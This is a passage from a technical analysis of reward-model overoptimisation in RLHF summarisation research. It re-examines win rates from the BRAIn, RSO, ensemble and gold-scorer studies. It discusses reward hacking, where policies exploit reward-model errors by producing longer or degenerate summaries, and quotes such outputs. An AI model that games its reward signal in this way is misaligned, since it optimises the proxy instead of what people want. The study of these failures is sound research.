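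Ties are a further difficulty, and they affect the result more than one might expect. The judge prompt let Mixtral declare a tie, while the formula assumes that it always picks a side. Pandey and colleagues define a win as the policy's output getting the higher rating, so a tie presumably counts against the policy. They don't report how often Mixtral called one. If it did so on a fixed share of posts regardless of the RM's verdict, the predictions set from DPO's figures become:

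| Method | Observed (%) | No ties | 10% ties | 20% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-sft | 60.55 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| RSO | 60.41 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| BRAIn | 64.74 | 62.6 | 63.8 | 64.9 |

If 20% of comparisons were ties, BRAIn's judge win rate would be almost exactly as expected, while those of DPO-sft and RSO would be a little over two standard errors too low. The results would then favour the reward-hacking reading. A tie rate that high may be unlikely when one of the summaries is a weak reference, but the published figures don't rule it out.

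In all these variants, the judge win rate plotted against the RM win rate is a straight line as long as the tie rate and the agreement rates are the same for every policy. The four TL;DR results miss even the best-fitting line by an amount that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Agreement therefore probably did change between methods, but we can't tell from the fit whether it rose for BRAIn or fell for DPO-sft and RSO. Constant agreement can't explain the results on Anthropic's dialogue data, where the RM win rates are 54.60% for DPO and 87.37% for DPO-sft, while the Mixtral win rates are about 67% for both. Under the formula, the judge win rate can never be further from 50% than the RM win rate, but for DPO it is.

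The individual verdicts would largely settle the matter. For each policy, one could count the posts on which the two scorers agreed, separately for RM wins and RM losses, and see directly whether $a$ changed. The most informative posts are those where the RM scores the reference summary above DPO's but below DPO-sft's. On those posts, the judge should tend to change its verdict in the same direction if DPO-sft's gain is real, but not if the gain comes from RM errors, in which case the new summaries would probably share some visible habit. Running the judge twice on each post would also separate its random inconsistency from its consistent disagreements with the RM.

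Human labels would help too, but correcting the overall win rates would take a great many. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 human-labelled examples are enough to bring the interval for a corrected rate below 10 points. An interval of 1 point would take about 100 times as many, or 20,000. Far fewer labels would show whether people agree with the RM where its verdict changed, since only those few hundred posts would need labelling.

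### The reward model's home advantage

DPO is the only one of the four methods trained without an RM, so part of DPO-sft's 4-point lead over DPO may simply come from fitting the scoring RM's biases. A similar effect would occur with any imperfect RM, even one whose errors were too small to make the summaries worse.

DPO-sft also trained on pairs sampled from the SFT model it was fine-tuning, while DPO's human-labelled pairs came from elsewhere. Pandey and colleagues note that the original DPO work considered it ideal to sample pairs from the SFT model and have people label them. Better-matched samples could have improved DPO-sft's summaries while the RM's labelling errors made them worse, and the two effects could have cancelled out in the judge's win rate. Separating them would require human labels on the SFT model's own samples.

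The RM and the judge agree closely when DPO is excluded. DPO-sft and RSO score about the same on both measures, and BRAIn leads them by 4.0 to 4.4 points with the RM and by 4.2 to 4.3 points with the judge. These three methods shared a training RM, so comparing them is much fairer. The evidence for reward hacking on TL;DR therefore comes entirely from the comparison with DPO, the only method that had no training RM.

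It is also unclear how independent the judge was. Pandey and colleagues evaluated each policy every 1,000 training steps and kept the checkpoint with the best win rate against the reference summaries on validation posts, but they don't say which scorer they used. If they used the RM, then even the DPO checkpoint was chosen using the RM. If they used Mixtral, they chose the policies using the same judge that later scored them, which is itself a source of bias.

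### GPT-4's direct comparisons

Pandey and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare BRAIn's summaries directly with those from each of the other methods. They say cost limited this comparison to 500 TL;DR posts.

| BRAIn against | BRAIn wins (%) | Ties (%) | BRAIn loses (%) | Margin (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1 | 19.6 | 38.3 | 3.8 | −4.1 to 11.7 |
| DPO-sft | 45.2 | 18.9 | 35.9 | 9.3 | 1.4 to 17.2 |
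| RSO | 45.1 | 17.6 | 37.3 | 7.8 | −0.1 to 15.7 |

The paper gives no intervals for these results. The ones above use the standard error of a difference between wins and losses on the same posts,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W + L - (W-L)^2}{n}}$$

where $W$ and $L$ are the shares of wins and losses. It comes to about 4 points in all three comparisons. (42.1% of 500 is not a whole number of posts, so the true count must have been slightly different, but not by enough to matter here.)

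Only BRAIn's margin over DPO-sft is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The margin over RSO narrowly misses that level, and the margin over DPO is smaller than its own standard error. None of the three is significant under a stricter threshold that allows for multiple comparisons. All three favour BRAIn, as does Mixtral's much larger sample, so BRAIn's advantage is probably real. But a margin of 3.8 points would need about 2,100 posts to reach significance, and GPT-4 judged less than a quarter of that number.

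In GPT-4's comparisons, BRAIn's smallest margin is over DPO, which the RM ranked last. Its margin over DPO-sft is only 5.5 points larger, with a standard error of about 5.7 if we treat the comparisons as independent, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 prefers DPO's summaries to DPO-sft's. Such a preference would reverse the RM's ranking of the two methods and be better evidence of reward hacking than Mixtral's flat row. Pandey and colleagues did not have GPT-4 compare DPO with DPO-sft directly.

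## Four scorers on the same summarisers: the 2023 RSO experiment

A single RM and, for most comparisons, a single judge scored the BRAIn summarisers, so the results can't show whether a different RM or human raters would have revealed a problem. A year earlier, in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced RSO, Liu, Zhao and colleagues scored summarisers with the training RM, a second RM, an LLM judge and paid human raters. In one comparison the judge disagrees with both RMs, and in another the raters disagree with all three automatic scorers.

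### Nine summarisers

To approximate the best policy's summaries for RSO, the team sampled 64 summaries of each post from the SFT model, scored them with the RM, and accepted each one with probability

$$\exp\left(\frac{r - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right), \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates still available. A summary that scores 0.5 below the best passes 37% of the time, and one that scores 2 below passes less than 2% of the time. They repeated this until they had eight summaries, then arranged these in four pairs for the RM to label. With $\beta$ near 0 the procedure simply keeps the eight highest scorers. That did worse than $\beta = 0.5$ even by the RM's own win rate.

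The team compared RSO's pairs with two other sources of training pairs. "Direct" training uses the human-labelled pairs, and "sft-sample-rank" uses RM-labelled pairs of ordinary samples from the SFT model, as DPO-sft does in the BRAIn paper. They combined each of the three sources with three loss functions, which gave nine summarisers, all starting from T5-large, an open 770-million-parameter model from Google.

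DPO's loss was one of the three. Another was the hinge loss that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, had applied to the same Reddit data. In the form used for RSO it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; 1 - \gamma\,[\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)]\big)\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.05$, a pair stops contributing to the loss once the preferred summary's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by 20, which makes it about 485 million times as probable as the rejected one. Unlike DPO's loss, this one doesn't use the SFT model's probabilities. The third loss, "hinge-norm", adds them by dividing each summary's probability by the SFT model's.

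The missing SFT term matters when the two summaries differ in length. Every extra token lowers a summary's probability, so a preferred summary that is ten tokens longer might start 14 log units behind. The hinge loss then keeps pushing until the gap has shifted by 34 units, whereas a shift of 6 is enough if the preferred summary is ten tokens shorter. Under hinge-norm, both pairs need a shift of 20. The plain hinge loss therefore pushes hardest on pairs in which people chose the longer summary, which seems likely to teach the policy to write long summaries.

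When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human pairs, summary length kept growing, although the loss fell as it should. Even at the best checkpoint, which they picked with an RM, summaries averaged 41.0 words, compared with 27.1 for the reference summaries and 23.6 for the SFT model. Their explanation was that the human-labelled pairs came from other models and didn't resemble what their SFT model wrote.

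### Four scorers

The training RM, an 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, reads a post with two summaries and outputs "A" or "B". It matched the human choice on 73.23% of validation pairs. Zhao and colleagues had found this pairwise format about 2 points more accurate than scoring summaries one at a time. RSO needs a score for each summary, so the team compared every candidate with one random SFT sample and used the candidate's log-odds of winning as its score.

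The second RM, which the paper calls "gold", was PaLM 2-S, a smaller member of Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family of language models. It was slightly more accurate, at 76.07%. (In some other experiments a gold scorer generates the training labels, which makes it the truth by construction. This one learned from the same human preferences as the training RM.)

The judge was PaLM 2-L, a larger model in the PaLM 2 family, prompted with five worked comparisons in a setup called AutoSxS (automatic side-by-side). For each post, the team averaged eight verdicts, four of them with the summaries in swapped order. An average too close to a tie counted for neither side. The last scorers were 47 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with three assigned to each post.

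For every summariser, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training-RM win rate, so they used that RM to select checkpoints even for the policies trained on human pairs.

### The judge reverses the reward models' ranking

The clearest disagreement is between DPO and SLiC-direct, the policy trained on human pairs with the plain hinge loss:

| Scorer | DPO win rate (%) | SLiC-direct win rate (%) | Difference (points) |
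|---|---|---|---|
| Training RM (T5-XXL) | 84.35 | 86.92 | +2.57 |
| Gold RM (PaLM 2-S) | 76.09 | 79.76 | +3.67 |
| Judge (PaLM 2-L) | 67.72 | 60.54 | −7.18 |

The validation and test splits have about 6,000 posts each. With that many posts, all three differences are at least four standard errors, so chance can't explain the reversal.

A constant rate of disagreement between the scorers cannot account for the RSO results either, although it accounted for DPO-sft in the BRAIn results. Fitting the same formula to DPO's figures in the RSO experiment gives an agreement rate of 0.76 between the training RM and the judge. The table below uses that rate to predict the judge win rate of each of the other summarisers.

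| Loss | Training pairs | RM win rate (%) | Judge win rate (%) | Predicted (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | direct | 84.35 | 67.72 | (fitted) | |
| DPO | sft-sample-rank | 88.63 | 69.02 | 69.9 | −0.9 |
| DPO | RSO | 92.37 | 71.86 | 71.9 | 0.0 |
| hinge-norm | direct | 83.93 | 66.63 | 67.5 | −0.9 |
| hinge-norm | sft-sample-rank | 88.04 | 68.46 | 69.6 | −1.2 |
| hinge-norm | RSO | 92.80 | 70.84 | 72.1 | −1.2 |
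| hinge | direct | 86.92 | 60.54 | 69.0 | −8.5 |
| hinge | sft-sample-rank | 90.15 | 67.34 | 70.7 | −3.4 |
| hinge | RSO | 93.36 | 69.26 | 72.4 | −3.1 |

The formula predicts well for the six summarisers whose loss includes the SFT model. Most of its five predictions for this group miss by about one standard error or less. All three plain hinge policies fall short of their predictions by roughly three standard errors or more, and SLiC-direct by almost nine. This is much better evidence of a real problem than anything in the BRAIn table, because the shortfall varies with the loss function and appears with every source of pairs.

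The disagreement between the RM and the judge also appears on news articles. The team started from the SFT model trained on Reddit posts and tested the resulting policies on CNN/DailyMail, without using any reference summaries or human preferences from that dataset. They trained the direct policies only on Reddit data. For the other two sources of pairs, the SFT model wrote summaries of news articles and the RM labelled them. For each source of pairs, the plain hinge loss had a higher win rate than DPO's loss under the training RM and a lower one under the judge. With direct training, for example, switching from DPO's loss to the hinge loss raised the RM win rate from 61.31% to 64.18% and lowered the judge win rate from 37.36% to 33.63%.

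Liu and colleagues call the hinge results reward hacking and blame a loss that relies too heavily on the reward and ignores the SFT model. The term, in its usual sense, fits the two hinge policies trained on RM-labelled pairs. It fits SLiC-direct less well, because the RM supplied none of that policy's labels and the policy could have exploited it only through the choice of checkpoint. It is more likely that the policy and the RM learned the same bias from the same human labels, so the RM scored that bias highly.

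Length probably isn't the only reason the judge scores the RSO paper's two SLiC policies almost 7 points apart. In the SLiC-HF experiments, the corresponding policy trained on RM-labelled pairs wrote 38.0 words on average, only three fewer than the direct one, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap.

### Why the second reward model saw nothing wrong

The gold RM was a different model from the training RM, with larger gains in accuracy, but it also ranked SLiC-direct above DPO. SLiC-direct's lead is 0.21 with both RMs when the win rates are converted to log-odds, which makes win rates at different levels easier to compare.

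The best-of-16 example from the discussion of OpenAI's experiment helps to explain this. The winner's expected score there was 1.25 of quality, $q$, plus 1.25 of error, $e$. Now let a second scorer rate the same winner. Its score is $s' = q + e'$, where $e'$ varies as much as $e$ and has a correlation of $r$ with it. Since the winner's $e$ averages 1.25, its $e'$ averages $1.25r$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[s'_{\text{best}}] = 1.25 + 1.25r = 1.25(1+r)$$

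With $r = 0$, the second scorer gives the true gain of 1.25. With $r = 1$, it gives 2.5, the same as the training RM, so it is useless as a check. At $r = 0.5$, it gives about 1.9, which overstates the gain by half. A good check needs a low $r$, which a second RM trained on the same labels may well lack. For example, if labellers tended to choose longer summaries, both RMs will learn to favour length. Higher validation accuracy doesn't help, because the validation labels contain the same tendency.

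In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran an experiment on TL;DR that comes close to measuring $r$. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preferences, changing only the seed, which gave 25 RMs per size. The RMs were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

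The RMs were much less alike in which summaries they selected. Given 16 summaries of a post, two 3-billion-parameter RMs chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% of the time if they didn't. The other RMs also scored each selected summary. The gains below are measured from the average score of a single random summary, and the percentages are shares of the gain in the selecting RM's own scores.

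| Summaries to choose from | Gain by the selecting RM | Gain by RMs with the same pretraining | Gain by RMs with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.99 (89%) | 0.84 (76%) |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.58 (89%) | 1.35 (76%) |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 (89%) | 1.68 (76%) |

According to the formula, the gain on the second scorer should be a fraction $(1+r)/2$ of the gain on the selecting RM, however many summaries there are to choose from. The percentages are almost constant, as predicted, and imply $r \approx 0.78$ for RMs with the same pretraining and $r \approx 0.52$ for those with different pretraining.

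These values of $r$ assume that quality and error vary equally. RMs with smaller but wholly independent errors could also confirm 76% of one another's gains, so agreement between RMs can't by itself separate shared error from real quality. The difference between the last two columns is easier to interpret. Both columns show scores for the same winners, so the extra 0.23 from same-pretraining RMs at 16 summaries must be error they share with the selecting RM. That 0.23 includes only the error that comes from sharing a pretrained model. All 25 RMs were trained on the same preference data, so any error from the labels would appear in every column.

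Averaging several RMs runs into the same limit. If $k$ RMs have errors of variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{k}$$

Adding members shrinks the second term but does not change the first. In the best-of-16 example, averaging five RMs with $r = 0.78$ would raise the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.31. With $r = 0.52$ it would rise to 1.39, and with independent errors to about 1.6.

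Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles follow this order. The researchers used each single RM and each ensemble to pick the best of 64 summaries. A larger T5-XXL RM, trained on the same preference data, then compared the picks with the SFT model's ordinary output. Summaries picked by single 3-billion-parameter RMs won 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five RMs that shared a pretrained model and 90.0% for an ensemble of five with different pretraining.

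Ensembles also reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, but didn't eliminate it. When the team used single 220-million-parameter RMs and cut the weight on the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, the T5-XXL scorer's average reward for the policy fell from −0.40 to −1.78. With an ensemble of five separately pretrained RMs of that size, it fell from −0.37 to −0.82.

On TL;DR, every member of the ensemble rewarded length and copying from the post too much. The human labels favour these features only slightly. Training against the ensemble roughly doubled the length of the summaries and the longest string of characters they shared with the post. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members give usefully different scores to text like their training data but extrapolate in the same wrong direction when a policy moves far from it.

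Their last check is almost a repeat of the RSO comparison. They worried that the T5-XXL scorer would share errors with the RMs used in training, so they also prompted PaLM 2-L, which had not been trained on the preference data, to act as judge. Its judgements showed more reward hacking than the T5-XXL scores did. The PaLM 2-L win rate for policies trained against 3-billion-parameter RMs fell as the KL divergence grew, while the T5-XXL score for policies trained on single RMs of this size kept rising, from 1.59 to 1.73 at the two weakest penalties.

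Later work on ensembles has mostly tried to reduce the compute they need. *Helping or Herding?* notes that follow-up work using small add-on weights or weight averaging varied only the fine-tuning, which gives the less diverse kind of ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a new reward-model design, still lists inherited systematic bias as a weakness of single reward models.

The judge may still have been wrong about SLiC-direct. Its prompt contained worked comparisons with written explanations, several of which praise concise summaries or criticise redundant ones. These examples probably bias the judge against a policy that writes long summaries, whether or not readers would mind the length. Both papers also used PaLM 2-L, so any bias against length peculiar to that model would show up in both. The shared-error explanation still seems better to me, or at least simpler, because it accounts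 for both the RMs' agreement and the link with the loss function.

 Only a human comparison of the two policies could settle it, and the crowd study compared sources of training pairs instead of loss functions.

### What the crowd raters preferred

The raters read a post and three summaries, one from each source of pairs. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 and then chose the best, with an option for no preference. Like the automatic scorers, they ranked RSO first. But they ranked direct above sft-sample-rank, choosing the direct summary 21% of the time and the sft-sample-rank summary 10% of the time, with average ratings of 3.84 and 3.74. The training RM, the gold RM and the judge all rank sft-sample-rank above direct.

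First choices among three options can mislead. RSO and sft-sample-rank both train on the SFT model's own samples, labelled by the same RM, so their summaries may be similar. A rater who likes their shared style will usually pick RSO, which leaves few votes for sft-sample-rank. Even if the remaining 69% of choices, which went to RSO or to no preference, had all gone to RSO, sft-sample-rank would still beat direct head to head if at least 58% of those raters preferred it to direct.

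Something like this happened in the crowd study that Zhao and colleagues ran earlier on 100 posts, with four summaries each. Raters gave the reference summaries an average of 3.17 and those of a further fine-tuned SFT model 3.32, yet they chose the reference as best 13% of the time and the other only 5%. In the RSO study, however, the ratings point the same way as the choices, and vote splitting doesn't affect ratings. (A summary might still look worse beside a better one in the same style.)

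Careless raters are a less convincing explanation. Random clicking brings the options' shares closer together, so it is more likely to hide a preference than reverse it. In *LiPO* (2024), which compared three other training methods on TL;DR, 50 Mechanical Turk raters recruited in the same way also agreed with the automatic scorers about which method was best.

Sample size is harder to assess, because the RSO paper doesn't give the number of posts. If it was 100, as in the earlier study, the 11-point difference in first choices is two standard errors, just enough for significance at the usual 5% level. The difference in ratings is only 0.1. If the gap between two summaries' average ratings has a standard deviation of 0.8 across posts, which is a guess, that difference would need about 250 posts to be significant.

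The agreement among the three automatic scorers is also weaker evidence than a three-to-one majority suggests, because the two RMs share their training data and the gold RM therefore adds little. With DPO's loss, sft-sample-rank leads direct by 4.3 points on the training RM but by only 1.3 on the judge, about one and a half standard errors. The BRAIn paper made the same comparison and found a 4.1-point gain with its RM and almost none with Mixtral. These results make it doubtful that relabelling the SFT model's samples with an RM improves summaries by nearly as much as the RM win rate implies. The crowd study is too uncertain to show that relabelling makes them worse.

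### Near the ceiling

Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with T5-XXL as the policy, a model as large as the training RM. Switching from DPO to RSO raised the RM win rate from 94.04% to 98.29%, but the judge win rate only from 85.03% to 86.01%. With about 6,000 posts, the RM win rate rose by around 12 standard errors and the judge win rate by about one and a half.

Policy size affected the judge win rate far more than the training method did. DPO's judge win rate was 67.72% with the smaller policy and 17 points higher with the larger one. The implied agreement between the judge and the RM also rose, from 0.76 to 0.90, as one would expect if the larger policy's wins over the reference summaries were clearer.

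At that rate of agreement, RSO's judge win rate should have been 88.4%, about three standard errors above the observed figure. The gap might reflect mild reward hacking. But the last few posts on which the RM's result changes are probably close calls, where the two scorers may agree little more often than chance. If so, winning those posts adds almost nothing to the judge win rate. *LiPO* reports similar figures for its own T5-XXL policy, with an RM win rate of 97.32% and a judge win rate of 83.79%.

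A summariser with an RM win rate of 98.29% already wins on all but about 100 of 6,000 posts. A better summariser can raise that rate only by winning on those 100, however much it improves the other 5,900 summaries.

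## Experiments that replace human preference with a gold scorer

The RSO crowd study couldn't determine which of two sources of training pairs gave better summaries, and measuring a whole overoptimisation curve takes far more human labels than that study used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, first released in October 2022) therefore uses a large reward model instead of human labellers. This gold scorer labels the training pairs and later rates the trained policy, as human labellers did in OpenAI's 2020 test.

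### A reward model that defines quality

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models and general instructions, not Reddit posts. Each ran in four steps:

1. A fine-tuned policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompt. The gold scorer, an RM with 6 billion parameters, scores both, and the higher score wins.
2. A smaller RM, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from about 90,000 of these pairs. It sees only which response won.
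3. Best-of-$n$ sampling or PPO optimises the policy against the small RM.
4. The gold scorer rates the optimised policy's responses.

The small RM imitates the gold scorer as an ordinary training RM imitates people, so the researchers can measure its error on any response by running the gold scorer. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, much as labellers' preference had in 2020, while the small RM's score kept climbing.

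One published example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter RM chose "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it chose a remark about tornadoes, which raised the RM's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000, it chose a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold scorer therefore rates the pothole definition above the correct answer, a sponge. Within the experiment this doesn't count as a mistake, because the gold score defines quality.

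### Gold reward as a function of KL

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold reward. Both use the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and count the initial policy's average reward as 0:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$\alpha$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall. Each formula has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is not the weight on the KL penalty. The authors attribute the downturn mainly to the small RM scoring text unlike its training data. Independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the earlier best-of-16 example, can't produce it.

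Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 (5.9 nats, or $d \approx 2.43$). It also predicted gold scores well when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ (10.0 nats, or $d \approx 3.16$). With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the predicted gold reward is 1.25 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 1.16 at $n = 60{,}000$, so sampling sixty times as much gives a slightly worse result.

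Larger RMs had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimisation. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, although the authors warn that this may depend on their settings.

### Noisy labels and limited data

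Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer. To mimic disagreement among human annotators, they flipped 25% of the gold labels in some runs. They trained five small RMs on the same pairs with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the RMs.

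With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, the second and third rules showed no overoptimisation, even with noisy labels. Plain averaging did overoptimise when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the second and third rules also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation. A single RM needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues found less encouraging results on TL;DR, where every ensemble member overvalued length. The use of a gold scorer may explain part of the difference. Flipped labels are random errors, whereas human labels also contain systematic biases that every ensemble member can learn and exaggerate. If the gold scorer has such a bias, the experiment counts it as true quality and does not penalise an ensemble for reproducing it.

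How far a policy can safely move depends on how much labelled data the small RM had, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out that relationship. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they prove that the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gold rewards and $p$ the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this ceiling. More comparisons can, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

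The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and general chat prompts. For the smallest training RM with clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. With noisy labels, $\log M$ did marginally better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. The slow growth is therefore better established than the square root of the logarithm, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better than $\log M$ for the larger RMs with clean labels.

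### SignCert-PO on TL;DR

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) applied the gold design to Reddit summaries in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their main policy and its training RM both started from Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The gold scorer, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, labelled one pair of SFT summaries for each of about 116,000 posts, and the training RM learned from those labels.

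The baseline algorithm, Dr.GRPO, samples eight summaries of a post and calculates each one's advantage, which is its RM score minus the average score of the eight. Training then makes summaries with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

After 2,000 steps, the policy beat the reference summaries 21.0% of the time according to the gold scorer, hardly better than the SFT model's 15.7%. Gold reward had peaked at a KL of about 100 and then collapsed, while the training RM's score was still rising. On pairs of the policy's own summaries, the training RM's agreement with the gold scorer had fallen towards 50%, which is chance.

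The summaries had also visibly deteriorated. For a post by a 17-year-old who doesn't know how to let a girl down, the Dr.GRPO policy produced a string of fragments beginning "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl". A policy trained with Coste and colleagues' disagreement penalty produced "Help. Help help help" and continued in the same way, similar to the pleading in OpenAI's over-trained samples. That method ended at 6.1%, below the SFT model. It used three 410-million-parameter RMs, but replacing them with three 1-billion-parameter RMs didn't help.

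SignCert-PO, the method that Ono and colleagues propose, starts from the observation that an RM error does most harm when it flips the sign of an advantage, because training then reinforces a summary it should discourage. For each summary, the method calculates the smallest change to the RM's final layer that would flip the sign:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

where $A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the list of numbers that the RM's final layer receives for summary $j$, and $\bar h$ is the average of those lists over the eight summaries. It then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. A summary whose sign is hard to flip keeps most of its influence. One with $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$ gets a negative weight, so training pushes it the opposite way. In the best setting for Pythia 1B, $\epsilon$ was large enough to reverse 40% of the summaries in each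 batch.

The table gives the win rates of Pythia 1B policies against the reference summaries. BSPO and AdvPO are earlier methods for limiting reward hacking. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| Method | Skywork, end of training (%) | Skywork, best during training (%) | GPT-4.1 Nano (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 55.8 | 28.6 | 13.3 |
| Disagreement penalty | 6.1 | – | – | 3.5 |
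| BSPO | 40.4 | – | – | 21.9 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | – | – | 25.1 |
| DPO | 49.2 | 52.3 | – | – |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 43.7 |

SignCert-PO finishes 39 points ahead of Dr.GRPO, but Dr.GRPO had reached 55.8% earlier in training. The lead is about 6 points when each method is measured at its best, so most of the benefit is that the policy doesn't collapse if training runs too long. This is still useful, because someone training on human labels has no gold scorer to help them decide when to stop.

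More labels also prevented most of the collapse. With five pairs per post instead of one, plain Dr.GRPO ended at 63.3% in a single run. With 20 pairs per post, it ended at 64.1%, while the six SignCert-PO settings ended between 43.0% and 56.1%. Ono and colleagues attribute the poor results with 20 pairs to an overfitted RM, but SignCert-PO can evidently do worse than plain Dr.GRPO. In the 43.0% run, the training RM agreed with the gold scorer on 69% of pairs of the policy's own summaries, compared with 60% for Dr.GRPO. As with OpenAI's 2020 policy, good agreement on such pairs doesn't necessarily mean the summaries are good.

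The advantage also depends on the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, SignCert-PO scored 66.0%, Dr.GRPO 66.9% and BSPO 78.3%.

### What a gold win rate measures

A gold win rate measures how well labelled pairs, a smaller RM and policy training preserve the gold scorer's preferences. Those preferences include the gold scorer's biases, so a gold scorer that produced the labels is not an independent judge of summary quality. In the RSO experiment, the gold RM did not produce the labels. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their own design is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

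For the larger policies, Ono and colleagues changed the gold scorer to GPT-4.1 Nano, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI. Because scorer type and policy size change together, the rise in SignCert-PO's win rate from 60.0% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy to 72.0% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one may not come from size. When GPT-4.1 Nano scores both policies, the smaller one has the higher win rate, at 78.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the smaller policy was trained with Skywork's labels and the larger with GPT-4.1 Nano's.

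Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is the closest to an independent judge here because it belongs to a different model family from the policies, the training RMs and both gold scorers. It ranks the five methods it scored in the same order as Skywork does. In log-odds, SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO is 1.6 under Gemma and 1.7 under Skywork, so the improvement is not specific to the gold scorer. But SignCert-PO's summaries usually beat the reference summaries under Skywork and usually lose to them under Gemma. The study had no human raters, so it cannot establish which judge is right.

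Researchers can also check a gold scorer before relying on it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used two newer Skywork RMs for its gold reward and compared their verdicts with those of judges from unrelated model families. The judges agreed with the gold reward on 85 to 87% of pairs, and the two RMs agreed with each other on 91%. This is fairly reassuring, though agreement on a calibration set of 444 pairs may not carry over to the odd text that an over-trained policy produces.

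The gold scorer can be a language model instead of an RM with a numerical output. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses one that returns a short verdict, much like an LLM judge, and these verdicts still provide the training signal for the smaller models.

### Choosing settings by the reported measure

Ono and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the weight on the KL penalty) by gold win rate on the evaluation posts, then reported that same win rate. This inflates the result, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to have benefited from luck.

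Suppose, for example, that six training runs all have a true win rate of 60%, and that a gold scorer estimates each on 512 posts. The standard error is about 2.2 points. A second scorer, with independent errors, estimates the same runs on 512 different posts. The simulated readings might look like this:

| Run | Gold scorer (%) | Selection scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58.1 | 60.9 |
| B | 61.6 | 57.8 |
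| C | 59.4 | 62.7 |
| D | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| E | 57.5 | 60.2 |
| F | 60.7 | 59.1 |

Someone who selects by the gold scorer picks run D and reports 62.9%, while someone who selects by the second scorer picks run C and reports its gold win rate, 59.4%. The second figure could also have come out too high, but it isn't biased upward. Over many repetitions, the reported win rate averages 62.7% with the first procedure and 60% with the second.

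More generally, if $k$ runs have the same true win rate $W$, and each scorer's estimates have standard error $s$, the average reported figure is

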